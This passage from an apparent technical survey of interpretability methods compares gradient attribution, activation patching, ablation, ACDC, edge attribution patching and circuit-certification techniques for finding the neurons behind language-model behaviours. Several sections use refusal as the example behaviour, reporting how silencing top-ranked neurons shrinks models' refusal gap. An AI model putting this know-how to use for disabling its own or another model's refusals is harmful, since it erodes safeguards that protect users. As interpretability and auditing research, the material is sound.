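where *c* measures how strongly the neuron's down-projection column pushes towards the refusal tokens and away from the compliance tokens. Leaving aside normalisation, *c* is the slope of *F* along the direct route from the neuron to the logits. Attribution patching uses the full slope, which also includes the neuron's influence on later layers. Perturbation probing is therefore attribution patching with part of the gradient missing (and the opposite sign). For Gemma models, where the shortcut fails, Liu and colleagues replace *c* with a slope that they measure by nudging each neuron up and down. The result is attribution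 patching by a slower route. If one of these methods is task-specific, so is the other.

They also object that an unsigned gradient ranking mixes neurons that promote a behaviour with neurons that oppose it. This criticism is fair for rankings by gradient size. On Qwen3.5-2B, silencing the top ten neurons in such a ranking increased the refusal gap by 32%. Attribution patching does give signed scores, but Liu and colleagues' algorithm takes the root mean square of each neuron's scores over all the prompts. This value is never negative, so their final ranking is also unsigned.

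Ignoring the rest of the gradient may have weakened perturbation probing in these tests. Silencing fifty neurons chosen by IG lowered the refusal gap the most on four of six models, including two from the Qwen family. On Llama-3.2-3B, the gap fell by 49% with IG and 34% with perturbation probing. Perturbation probing did clearly better on Qwen3-4B, with a 61% drop against 52% for the best gradient method, and the sixth model was close to a tie. All six comparisons concern refusal, so we can't tell from them whether a gradient method would pick the same neurons for a different behaviour.

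### One ranking for each of 46 tasks

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used attribution patching to rank the feed-forward neurons of six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks. The tasks cover language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each of these draws on a different network in the brain, and the researchers wanted to know whether language models have a similar division of labour.

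Each task consists of contrast pairs, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =", and *F* is the logit difference between the two answers. The researchers measured activations at the last token before the answer and added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs. For each task, they kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. To compare two tasks, they divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one.

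Gradients picked out largely different important neurons for different tasks. The average overlap between lists was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, which means that two lists shared roughly 23% of their neurons in the first case and 6% in the second. A clustering algorithm given only these overlaps largely recovered the four domains.

Han and colleagues then tested the lists. They took the top neurons for one task, ran the model on another task, and replaced those neurons' activations with their values from the other prompt of the pair.

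| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop within domain (points) | Accuracy drop in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference in accuracy drops was statistically significant for every domain except social reasoning. This is strong evidence against the claim that gradients are task-agnostic, at least for a logit difference with a contrast pair. The claim is still partly true, because even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than the roughly 0.05% overlap expected between two random lists of this length. Longer lists are also less specific. With the top 5% of neurons, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2%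 between them.

The claim about cognition is less secure than the claim about gradients. Tasks in the same domain often have similar prompts and answers. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples, and the answers to the symbolic arithmetic tasks are all numbers. Neurons that handle a format could therefore account for some of the overlap. Han and colleagues found that similarity of meaning doesn't explain all of the overlap. In GPT-2, which can't solve the reasoning tasks, they found only a division between language and everything else. Many of the 46 tasks have never been tried in a brain scanner, so assigning them to brain networks is partly a hypothesis.

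The accuracy drops depend heavily on the replacement value. Using an activation from the other prompt pushes the model towards the wrong answer, which is a harsher test than removing information. On Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy within formal reasoning fell by 32.9 points with activations from the other prompt, but by only 8.0 when Han and colleagues used each neuron's average activation and 6.2 when they used zero.

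## Testing neurons by intervention: activation patching and ablation

A gradient score estimates how *F* would respond if a neuron's activation changed, while activation patching makes the change during a run and measures the response. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced this kind of test to language models. Other researchers had already forced neurons on or off in image generators and translation systems, but Mueller and colleagues credit the 2020 study with making causal methods popular.

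Vig and colleagues used activation patching to study gender bias in GPT-2. In their example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, so the ratio of "he" to "she" is 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio is 13.1. To test a single unit, they ran the model on the "nurse" prompt with that unit set to its activation on "man", and measured the relative increase in the ratio. Their units were coordinates of the layers' output vectors, not feed-forward neurons. In GPT-2 small, patching the top 4% of these units had as much effect as patching all of them.

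The separate effects of all the units added up to 4.0, but patching them together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that the units reinforce each other. Much of the gap could come from the metric, though, which measures the relative change in a ratio. An effect of 112.3 means that the ratio grew 113-fold. About 475 independent units could do this if each raised the ratio by 1%, because the increases multiply, yet their separate effects would add up to only 4.75. This comparison is rough, since the published figures are averages over many prompts. A logit difference avoids the problem because independent effects on it add up.

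### Patching in two directions

Patching needs a contrast pair whose tokens line up, so that each position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. The procedure for one neuron is:

1. Run the model on the original prompt, store the activations and record *F*.
2. Do the same for the counterfactual prompt.
3. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite the neuron's activation with its value from the counterfactual run. Let the later layers recompute everything that depends on it.
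4. Record the change in *F*, then repeat step 3 for the next neuron.

To save computation, researchers often rank neurons with a faster method and patch only the top ones. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) judge gradient estimates by how closely they match patching results.

Heimersheim and Nanda call the procedure above noising, because it puts counterfactual values into the original run. It tests whether the neuron's original activation is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising goes the other way, putting an original value into the counterfactual run to test whether that value is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. The two can give different answers, as they do in the toy network:

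| Neuron | Noising: fall in *F* from 7 | Denoising: rise in *F* from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 9 |

Neither column adds up to 7, the difference between the two prompts, because D and E back each other up. Noising scores each of them 0, while denoising scores each the full 2 points that they jointly supply. Averaging the columns happens to give 7 here, but it fails for larger groups. If three neurons backed each other up, noising would score them 0 each and denoising 2 each, so their averages would total 3 instead of 2.

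The opposite happens when a behaviour needs two neurons at once. Suppose *F* contains 2·P·Q, and both P and Q go from 1 on the original prompt to 0 on the counterfactual. Noising either one removes the full 2 points, while denoising either one restores nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the two cases to OR and AND gates. Denoising finds both inputs to an OR gate, and noising finds both inputs to an AND gate, so a researcher who doesn't know which kind of gate the neurons form needs to patch in both directions.

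GPT-2 small has a name-copying attention head that looks sufficient but isn't necessary. Munigety took the head's output at the last token and put it into a run on a prompt with different names. This alone recovered 102% of the gap in *F* between the two prompts. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three main name-copying heads, including this one, changes *F* by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. The two experiments used different prompts, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

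A late neuron can also pass a sufficiency test by relaying a result that earlier units computed. In a hypothetical circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda use, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". If the counterfactual consists of random words, denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its stored activation already includes the effect of the head's output. Denoising the head alone does nothing, since the word "Peace" is still missing. Noising identifies both the head and the neuron.

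### Choosing the replacement value

Ablation replaces the activation with zero or an average instead of a value from a paired prompt. The choice of replacement affects the result even in the toy network. The table shows how far *F* falls when a researcher patches one neuron in the original run. It includes neuron G, whose activation is the same on both prompts.

| Neuron | Original | Counterfactual | Fall with the counterfactual value | Fall with zero | Fall with the average of the two |
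|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| G | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Replacing activations with their average misses C, because C's average activation of 2 is still above the point where C saturates. Replacing them with zero ranks G first, as gradients did with a zero baseline.

Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend counterfactual values. They consider zero an arbitrary replacement for a neuron's activation, and an average only slightly more principled. Ablation also picks up what the two prompts share, which counterfactual values miss, but it doesn't separate this from what differs. Ablation may still be better for someone who wants to know what the model would lose if they permanently deleted a neuron.

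Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. If *a* is the neuron's original activation, *m* is the midpoint between its original and counterfactual activations, and *v* is the replacement, then

dose = (*v* − *m*) / (*a* − *m*)

A neuron's original activation has a dose of +1, its counterfactual activation has a dose of −1, and the midpoint between them has a dose of 0. If the original activation is 4 and the counterfactual is 2, the midpoint is 3 and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −3, three times as far past the midpoint as the counterfactual. If the activations are 4 and −4, zero is the midpoint, so the dose is 0. Zero ablation therefore changes the first neuron much more than the second, relative to the difference between each neuron's two activations. As a result, a ranking by zero ablation mixes a neuron's importance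 with the size of the dose it received.

When no natural counterfactual exists, some researchers make one by adding random noise to the vectors of the key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping the names in the sentences about John and Mary. On normal prompts, the name-copying heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Swapping the names preserved this pattern with the roles reversed, while noise left the heads' attention split between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring an earlier group of heads, which determines where the name-copying heads attend, recovered all of the lost logit difference after a name swap but only about half after noise. Noise apparently damaged the mechanism as well as removing the information. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and recommend swapping words whenever a suitable substitute exists.

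### What a patch proves

Suppose that patching one neuron in layer 20 lowers the refusal score by an average of 1.5 on 100 contrast pairs. This supports only the narrow claim that, on prompts like these, replacing the neuron's activation on the harmful request with its activation on the harmless one lowers the score by 1.5 on average. The claim applies only when everything the model computed before that point stays the same and later layers are recomputed using the new activation.

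As with any intervention, the claim covers only this metric and these prompts. The neuron's effect also depends on the state of the other neurons, just as E's effect depends on whether D is active.

The result also doesn't show how the neuron acts. It might raise the logit of "Sorry" directly, or influence an attention head three layers later that raises it. Path patching can distinguish these cases by letting the changed activation reach only one chosen later component, while everything else receives the original value.

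A result of zero is harder to interpret than a large effect. The neuron may have no part in the behaviour, like A, but it may also have the same activation on both prompts, like G, or have a backup, like D. It could also have two effects on later layers that cancel out. The philosopher David Lewis's 1973 definition of causal dependence, which Mueller and colleagues quote, has the same problem with backups. It requires that the effect would not have happened without the cause. On the original prompt, the 2 points from D and E would still have been there if either neuron alone were removed, so by this definition the points depend on neither.

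### Units that make up for a loss

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts and compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output from a different prompt and all later layers respond to the change.

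For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, because later layers also lose an input they rely on. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, also lowered it less. For middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the loss. Replacing the output of a layer that directly adds 2 logits would therefore lower the answer's logit by only about 0.6.

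Dropout, an earlier explanation, can't explain this result because the model was trained without it. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the model learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favour robustness.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that many "backup" units are at work all the time, not only when another unit fails. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and defined *F* as the logit of the right verdict minus that of the wrong one. One feed-forward neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models accounted for 53–57% of the total effect. They moved these core neurons step by step from their original to their counterfactual activations and measured how the contributions of 81 other units changed, chosen because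 their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood.

Of the 81 units, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the dose, whereas a unit that switches on only after a failure should stay flat at first and then rise. Of these 68, 52 were "counterweights", whose contributions rose as the core neurons' signal weakened. Many counterweights lower *F* in a normal run, so they appear to help after an ablation simply because they have less signal to counteract. Straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at two intermediate doses fairly well, explaining 65–91% of the variance depending on the model. The researchers picked units with a particular vocabulary, so the proportion of counterweights is weak evidence about neurons in general.

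Layers also oppose each other when nobody intervenes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, a layer's output tends to point partly against the previous layer's output. The cosine similarity was usually between −0.15 and −0.3, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and removing it made some layers write in the direction of the removed output instead. This fits the idea that layers routinely counteract earlier ones, but such opposition can't fully explain backups, because the study found no such pattern in GPT-2, where researchers have documented backup heads in detail.

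Some of the GPT-2 backups seem to matter mainly after a failure. Gong and colleagues report that removing the three main name-copying heads together with eight known backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can get the same score as an irrelevant unit on any measure computed from the intact model, whether the measure uses the unit's activation, its gradient or the effect of ablating it alone.

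To fix this, they measure each candidate's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main units, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. In the toy network, removing D raises the effect of ablating E from 0 to 2, while the effect of ablating A stays at 0. In GPT-2 small, this ranking separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best score from the intact model. When the researchers instead started by removing other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40, so the backups are specific to the heads they replace.

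The method requires knowing which units to remove first. Gong and colleagues tested it on attention heads. Applying it to every neuron in Qwen3-4B would take about 700,000 forward passes per prompt, so a neuron search is more likely to use it on a shortlist. The search would then miss any backup neurons that the first ranking left out.

### Activations the model never produces

Patching can also put the model into a state that no prompt would cause. Suppose that, in normal use, the squares of two neurons' activations never add up to more than 1. On one prompt the activations are 0.9 and 0, and on another they are 0 and 0.9. Copying the first neuron's value into the second run gives 0.9 and 0.9, whose squares add up to 1.62. This combination of ordinary values never occurs in normal use, so later layers weren't trained to handle it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions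 on neural networks* (2025) proves that in a similar simple geometric setting, patching enough pairs of prompts is bound to produce such states.

Zero ablation is riskier because a neuron may never be at zero in normal use. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score replies, classes zero ablation as outside the normal range by construction and advises users to check how far the patched activations diverge. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer values from a paired prompt, partly because these tend to disturb the model less.

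A result obtained in an unusual state can still be valid if the model reaches its output by the same mechanism as in normal use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) calls divergence "pernicious" when the mechanism differs, and evaluates detectors on cases where the answer is known. It also cites evidence that patching estimates include interactions between units, and that these interactions grow with the distance between the normal and patched activations. Similarly, Ahmad and colleagues found that responses were close to linear between the original and counterfactual activations but levelled off beyond them. Testing a neuron at an intermediate value takes one more forward pass, and an abrupt jump in *F* between doses would be a reason to distrust the full patch.

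### The subspace illusion

Researchers sometimes patch a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, instead of whole neurons. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can have the intended effect on the model's output by activating a pathway that is dormant in normal use.

Adding one neuron, S, to the toy network shows how. S is at 0 on both prompts, although each unit of activation would add 3 to *F*. Neither S nor A can explain the difference between the prompts, because S doesn't vary between them and A has no effect on *F*.

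We now patch the direction that weights A and S equally. On the original prompt, their activations are (2, 0), which splits into (1, 1) along the direction and (1, −1) at right angles to it. On the counterfactual prompt, both parts are zero. Patching replaces the part along the direction with zero and leaves the rest, so the activations become (1, −1). This moves S from 0 to −1, and *F* falls by 3. The patch created this effect by turning the variation in A into a change in S, so the direction only appears to drive the behaviour.

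*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* notes that Wu and colleagues disputed how common this is in practice. Patching whole neurons avoids this particular problem, because replacing A, S or both with their counterfactual values leaves S at 0 and *F* unchanged. Patching directions taken from probes or sparse autoencoders can still have it, especially if someone has searched for the direction with the largest effect on *F*.

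### Locating a fact and editing it

In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a patching method called causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact, reasoning that this should be a good place to change it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Researchers add noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely. They then restore the original activations at one layer and one token at a time, and record how much of the lost probability returns. The results pointed to feed-forward layers at the landmark's name, followed by attention layers that carry the information to the end of the prompt.

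In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues compared each layer's tracing score with how well editing that layer changed the fact. They found that the tracing results hardly predicted which edits would work.

One explanation is that the localisation from tracing may be correct and still be no guide to editing. Tracing finds activations that restore the old answer, while an edit only has to give a new answer the highest logit. Since contributions to the residual stream add up, changing a layer so that it adds 10 to the logit of "Paris" could work whether or not that layer helped produce "Seattle".

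The localisation may also be weaker than it looked. Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing of feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of facts. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they added noise to the subject, but the peak was barely visible when they swapped the subject for a similar one. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. Meng and colleagues had also restored several neighbouring layers at once. In Zhang and Nanda's tests, this typically produced a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the layers' separate effects, and 40–75% higher in the original setting. A result that changes this much with the method is a poor basis for choosing a layer to edit, though Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that the original peak was an illusion.

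Both studies concern whole layers, but the difference between restoring an old answer and installing a new one applies to neurons too. A developer who plans to edit the neurons on a list has to test the edit itself, including whether it changes answers that should stay the same.

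## Searching for sets of units: automated circuit discovery

A behaviour usually depends on several units together, and measuring their effects separately doesn't identify which set matters. In the toy network's original run, only B and C have an effect when patched alone. But if a researcher keeps only those two and sets A, D and E to their counterfactual values, *F* is 5 instead of 7. The missing 2 points come from the backups, D and E.

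Testing every possible set of neurons would show which ones reproduce the behaviour. Each neuron is either in a set or out of it, so *n* neurons form 2ⁿ sets. The toy network's five neurons form 32 sets, and six of them reproduce the full 7. All six contain B, C and at least one of D and E, with or without A. For the 350,208 neurons of Qwen3-4B, the number of sets has about 105,000 digits. Even a shortlist of 50 neurons has about 10¹⁵ sets, so every practical method has to take a shortcut.

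### ACDC

The best-known shortcut is ACDC, which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, designed to automate work that researchers had been doing by hand. It treats the model as a graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, and an edge is a connection from one node to a later one. Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can replace one node's output in the input of a single later node and leave it unchanged everywhere else. The algorithm runs as follows:

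1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompts and store the activations.
2. Start with every edge in the circuit, and visit the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
3. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time. Give the edge its counterfactual value, run the model, and measure how far the output is from that of the full model.
4. If this distance has grown by less than a threshold τ, prune the edge for good. Otherwise, put it back.

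The usual distance is the KL divergence, which compares two sets of next-token probabilities and is zero if they are identical. A researcher can also use the change in *F*.

Unlike ordinary patching, ACDC runs each test on the model with everything pruned so far removed. This lets it find one of the two backups in the toy network. In the table, the units are neurons, and ACDC prunes any neuron whose removal lowers *F* by less than 0.5.

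| Neuron tested | *F* before | *F* after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | prune |
| B | 7 | 4 | keep |
| C | 7 | 5 | keep |
| D | 7 | 7 | prune |
| E | 7 | 5 | keep |

The circuit is B, C and E. It is fully faithful, since *F* is 7 with A and D at their counterfactual values. Yet ablating the circuit in the intact network leaves *F* at 2, because D compensates for the loss of E. If the search visits E before D, it prunes E and keeps D, although the two neurons are identical. Running the search in both orders would reveal both neurons. Conmy and colleagues treat the order as a setting, and changing it affected the results in one of their tasks.

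ACDC's best-known result comes from GPT-2 small and sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It did less well on the sentences about John and Mary, where some heads make the right answer less likely. With the logit difference as the metric, ACDC missed these heads because removing one raises *F*, which the pruning rule counts as no loss. With KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds.

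ACDC's results also depended on the values it used to replace activations. On two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, it performed poorly with counterfactual activations but recovered the exact circuit when it replaced activations with zeros.

The threshold limits how much each pruning step can add to the distance, but it doesn't limit the total. At τ = 0.01, a thousand prunings that each add 0.009 would all pass, and together they would add 9.

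ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge on every prompt. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. If the nodes were neurons, Qwen3-4B would have about 60 billion edges between neurons in different layers. Pruning whole neurons instead of edges would take 350,208 tests per prompt, the same number as patching each neuron alone, but the tests would have to run one after another because each depends on which neurons have already been removed.

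### Scoring every edge at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these tests with a gradient estimate. Edge attribution patching (EAP) gives the edge from node *u* to a later node *v* the score

score = (change in *u*'s output between the two prompts) · (slope of *F* with respect to *v*'s input)

Like attribution patching for neurons, this takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest scores, ignoring their signs. ACDC's cost, by contrast, grows with the number of edges, or roughly the square of the number of nodes. (Syed and colleagues call this growth exponential, which overstates it.)

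EAP's scores only estimate the effects of patching, and on a small model that completes Python documentation they explained just 27% of the variance in the real effects. EAP also scores each edge in the intact model, so unlike ACDC it can't detect that a unit matters after its backup is removed. In the toy network, where C is also saturated, EAP would keep only B.

Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that remain, which worked better than EAP alone on the documentation task. This avoids most of the tests, but ACDC can only remove edges, so it can't bring back C, D or E once EAP has dropped them.

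Hanna and colleagues dealt with saturation by averaging the slope at five points between the two prompts, as integrated gradients does. Their method, EAP-IG, needs five backward passes instead of one. It also works with KL divergence, which plain EAP can't use because the full model's divergence from itself is at its minimum, zero, where every slope is also zero.

In a test on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, one bad score ruined EAP's circuits. EAP scored the edge from the input to the first feed-forward layer too low, so many of the heads it selected had no route from the input, and the researchers' clean-up step removed them. When EAP selected 100 or 200 edges, the clean-up left nothing, and its circuits remained completely unfaithful until it selected 1,000. EAP-IG avoided the problem by ranking that edge to the feed-forward layer highly. Its ranking across all edges was no closer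 to that of real patching than EAP's, but it did better on the few edges that mattered most.

Like patching, both methods need prompts with matching token positions, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes. Neither determines how many edges to keep. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) sorts the edges by score and uses a binary search to find the smallest number that reaches a target. That search is reliable only if adding edges never makes the circuit worse, but an edge that works against the right answer can make it worse.

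### Learning a mask

A third approach trains the selection. Each edge or neuron gets a number *m* between 0 and 1, its mask, and the training minimises

loss = distance from the full model's output + λ(*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₙ)

Training adjusts the masks and leaves the model's own weights fixed. In one early version, which Conmy and colleagues adapted for comparison with ACDC, each unit's activation becomes *m* times its original value plus (1 − *m*) times its counterfactual value, where *m* is the unit's mask. After training, the method rounds every mask to 0 or 1. Because all the masks change together, it accounts for joint effects, unlike edge-by-edge scoring.

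Rounding can undo some of this. Suppose the distance in the toy network is the drop in *F*. C has an activation of 4, but an activation of 1 is enough for its full effect, so the penalty pushes its mask down to 0.25. Rounding then removes C, and *F* falls by 2. Other versions ablate units at random during training and use the mask *m* as the probability that a unit stays on. C's average contribution is then 2*m*, so its mask rises to 1 as long as λ is below 2.

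Neither version keeps both D and E, because one of them alone supplies the full 2 points and keeping the other would only increase the penalty. Which one survives depends on the starting values and chance, rather than on the order of visits.

| Method | Neurons kept | *F* from the circuit alone | *F* after ablating the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching one at a time | B, C | 5 | 2 |
| ACDC | B, C and D or E | 7 | 2 |
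| EAP | B | 3 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients, threshold 0.5 | B, C, D, E | 7 | 0 |
| Mask with random ablation | B, C and D or E | 7 | 2 |

Integrated gradients finds all four active neurons here because it splits the 2 points evenly between D and E. Any threshold above 1 would drop both, and *F* would fall to 5.

Training a mask takes many forward and backward passes and requires choosing λ. For the *MIB* benchmark, Mueller and colleagues ran one such method, uniform gradient sampling, on GPT-2 small and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. It used too much memory to be practical on models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters.

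More recent work combines these approaches. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes one team that used EAP-IG scores as the starting values for a learned mask. Another team recalculated the scores on resampled data, discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign, and chose the final set by integer programming, a technique for optimising yes-or-no choices.

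### Which searches are hard

All these methods are heuristics, and complexity theory gives us reason to doubt that anyone will find a fast exact one. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed a range of questions about feed-forward networks, with single neurons as the units. In the table, "hard" means at least as hard as every problem in the class NP (or, for the fifth question, coNP, which contains the same problems with the yes and no answers swapped). Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case of a hard problem in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

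| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can some set of at most *k* neurons reproduce the output by itself? | hard |
| Is there a set of at most *k* neurons whose removal changes the output? | hard |
| Can patching at most *k* neurons from another input produce that input's output? | hard |
| Do some *k* neurons include a member of every set that can reproduce the output? | hard |
| Does the output survive the loss of any *k* neurons from a given group? | hard, but feasible for small groups |
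| Find a set that reproduces the output, and one neuron it can't do without | easy |
| Which neurons are active on every example of a concept and on no others? | easy |

An auditor would ask the second question about refusal. The difficulty comes from searching for sets of neurons. The last question, about encoding, is easy because each neuron can be judged separately. Adolfi and colleagues say it would stay easy even if each neuron also had to have an effect when someone intervened on it.

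The first four questions are hard even for networks with few layers. It is also hard to find a set that is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within any chosen percentage of it. If a circuit must work on all possible inputs instead of one known input, the first question falls in a class that is thought to be harder still.

These worst-case results show that no fast algorithm works on every network, but trained language models may not be among the hard cases. Adolfi and colleagues say real networks may have a structure that makes the search easier, though they think the evidence so far is against it. The results also apply to circuits that must give the same output as the model, while practitioners usually accept a circuit that keeps most of *F*. Whether that tolerance makes the search easier is an open question. The results are relevant to searches for neurons in language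 models because transformers contain feed-forward layers, but they don't rule out finding a good answer for a particular model and behaviour.

The sixth question is easy because a binary search can answer it. The search puts the neurons in any order and tests the circuit made of the first half. It then tries a smaller group if that circuit works, or a larger one if it doesn't, until it reaches a group that works but fails without its last neuron. For Qwen3-4B this takes about 19 tests. In the toy network, with the neurons in alphabetical order, the search returns A, B, C and D. This circuit fails without D, but A is useless. Such a circuit is called quasi-minimal. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is suited to finding such circuits, which would explain why its results often include unnecessary parts.

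### What "minimal" can mean

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four degrees of minimality and illustrates them with a network that has two inputs, *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1, and six units. The first unit computes *y*, the second and third compute *x*, the fourth and fifth compute whether exactly one of *x* and *y* is 1, and the sixth is always 0. The output is 1 if an odd number of units are 1. The duplicates cancel, so the output always equals *y*.

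| Kind of circuit | What it guarantees | Example | Tests needed for *n* units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing one particular unit breaks it | units 1–5 | about log *n* |
| Locally minimal | removing any single unit breaks it | units 1, 2, 3 | up to about *n*² |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of units breaks it | units 2, 4 | *n*, under a condition |
| Smallest | no working circuit has fewer units | unit 1 | can grow exponentially |

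The second row shows why testing units one at a time isn't enough. Removing unit 2 or unit 3 alone breaks the circuit, because the other then has nothing to cancel it. Removing both leaves unit 1, which works perfectly. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* reports similar oddities in the standard definitions. For example, removing parts of an incomplete circuit can make it complete.

The condition in the third row is monotonicity, which means that adding units to a working circuit never breaks it. If it holds, a single pass of greedy pruning, much like ACDC's, always ends with a subset-minimal circuit. The toy network with neurons A to E satisfies this condition, and its circuits B, C, D and B, C, E are both subset-minimal. Both are also incomplete, because any minimal circuit in this network must leave out one of the two backups. A guarantee of minimality is therefore the wrong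 guarantee for someone who wants to find every neuron that could sustain the behaviour.

Hadad and colleagues' method for finding the smallest circuit also finds blocking sets, which are more useful for that purpose. A blocking set is a group of units whose removal breaks every possible circuit. In the toy network, the smallest blocking sets are B alone, C alone, and D with E. They show that D and E have to be silenced together, which a smallest circuit doesn't show because it contains only one member of each set. The researchers searched groups of up to three units. Qwen3-4B has about 7 × 10¹⁵ groups of three neurons, so this search would be feasible only on a short list of neurons.

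### Provable circuits

Hadad and colleagues also prove that their circuits are faithful, using software that checks properties of a neural network over a whole range of inputs. They join the circuit to a copy of the full network, and the software checks whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than a set tolerance. One guarantee holds for all small changes to the input, such as slightly altering every pixel of an image. The other holds when the units outside the circuit are set to any values they could take on inputs within a given region.

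They tested this on small image classifiers. On handwritten digits, where the units were neurons, ordinary pruning took 0.3 seconds and gave circuits of about 13 neurons, but only 19% of those circuits stayed faithful under all the small input changes. The proven circuits had about 16 neurons and all stayed faithful, but each took ten minutes to find. On small colour photographs, where the units were image filters, ordinary pruning took 0.2 seconds and finding a proven circuit took about 50 minutes.

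The proofs are exact statements about small regions around particular images. The equivalent for a language model is unclear, since slightly changing a token's vector doesn't give the vector of another token. The monotonicity that makes greedy pruning reliable also needs a strong assumption, that the network is still in a permitted state when one part takes its activations from one input and the rest from another. Patching experiments on language models often can't meet this condition. The main obstacle is the size of language models. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification software can't handle state-of-the-art models.

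### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee something weaker that is much cheaper to obtain. They ask whether a unit would still be in the circuit if someone had chosen slightly different examples. Their method works with any search algorithm:

1. Make 1,000 random subsets of the examples, deleting each example with probability *p*.
2. Run the search on every subset.
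3. Keep a unit if it appears in more than a share τ of the resulting circuits, exclude it if it is absent from more than τ of them, and otherwise abstain. Units with an abstention stay out of the final circuit.

The number of changed examples that the guarantee can tolerate is

*r* = log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*, rounded down

For images, the researchers used *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives *r* = 1. A changed example is missing from 60% of the subsets, and the search gives the same result on those. A unit that appeared in 95% of the circuits can therefore lose at most 40 percentage points, so it still appears in at least 55%, a majority. Tolerating five changes at the same τ would mean deleting about 89% of the examples each time, so the method needs a large dataset.

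Anani and colleagues say the procedure guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that the circuit stays the same. By this arithmetic, only the majority vote is certain to stay the same. A unit's share of the vote could fall from 95% to 55% after one change, and the procedure would then abstain on it.

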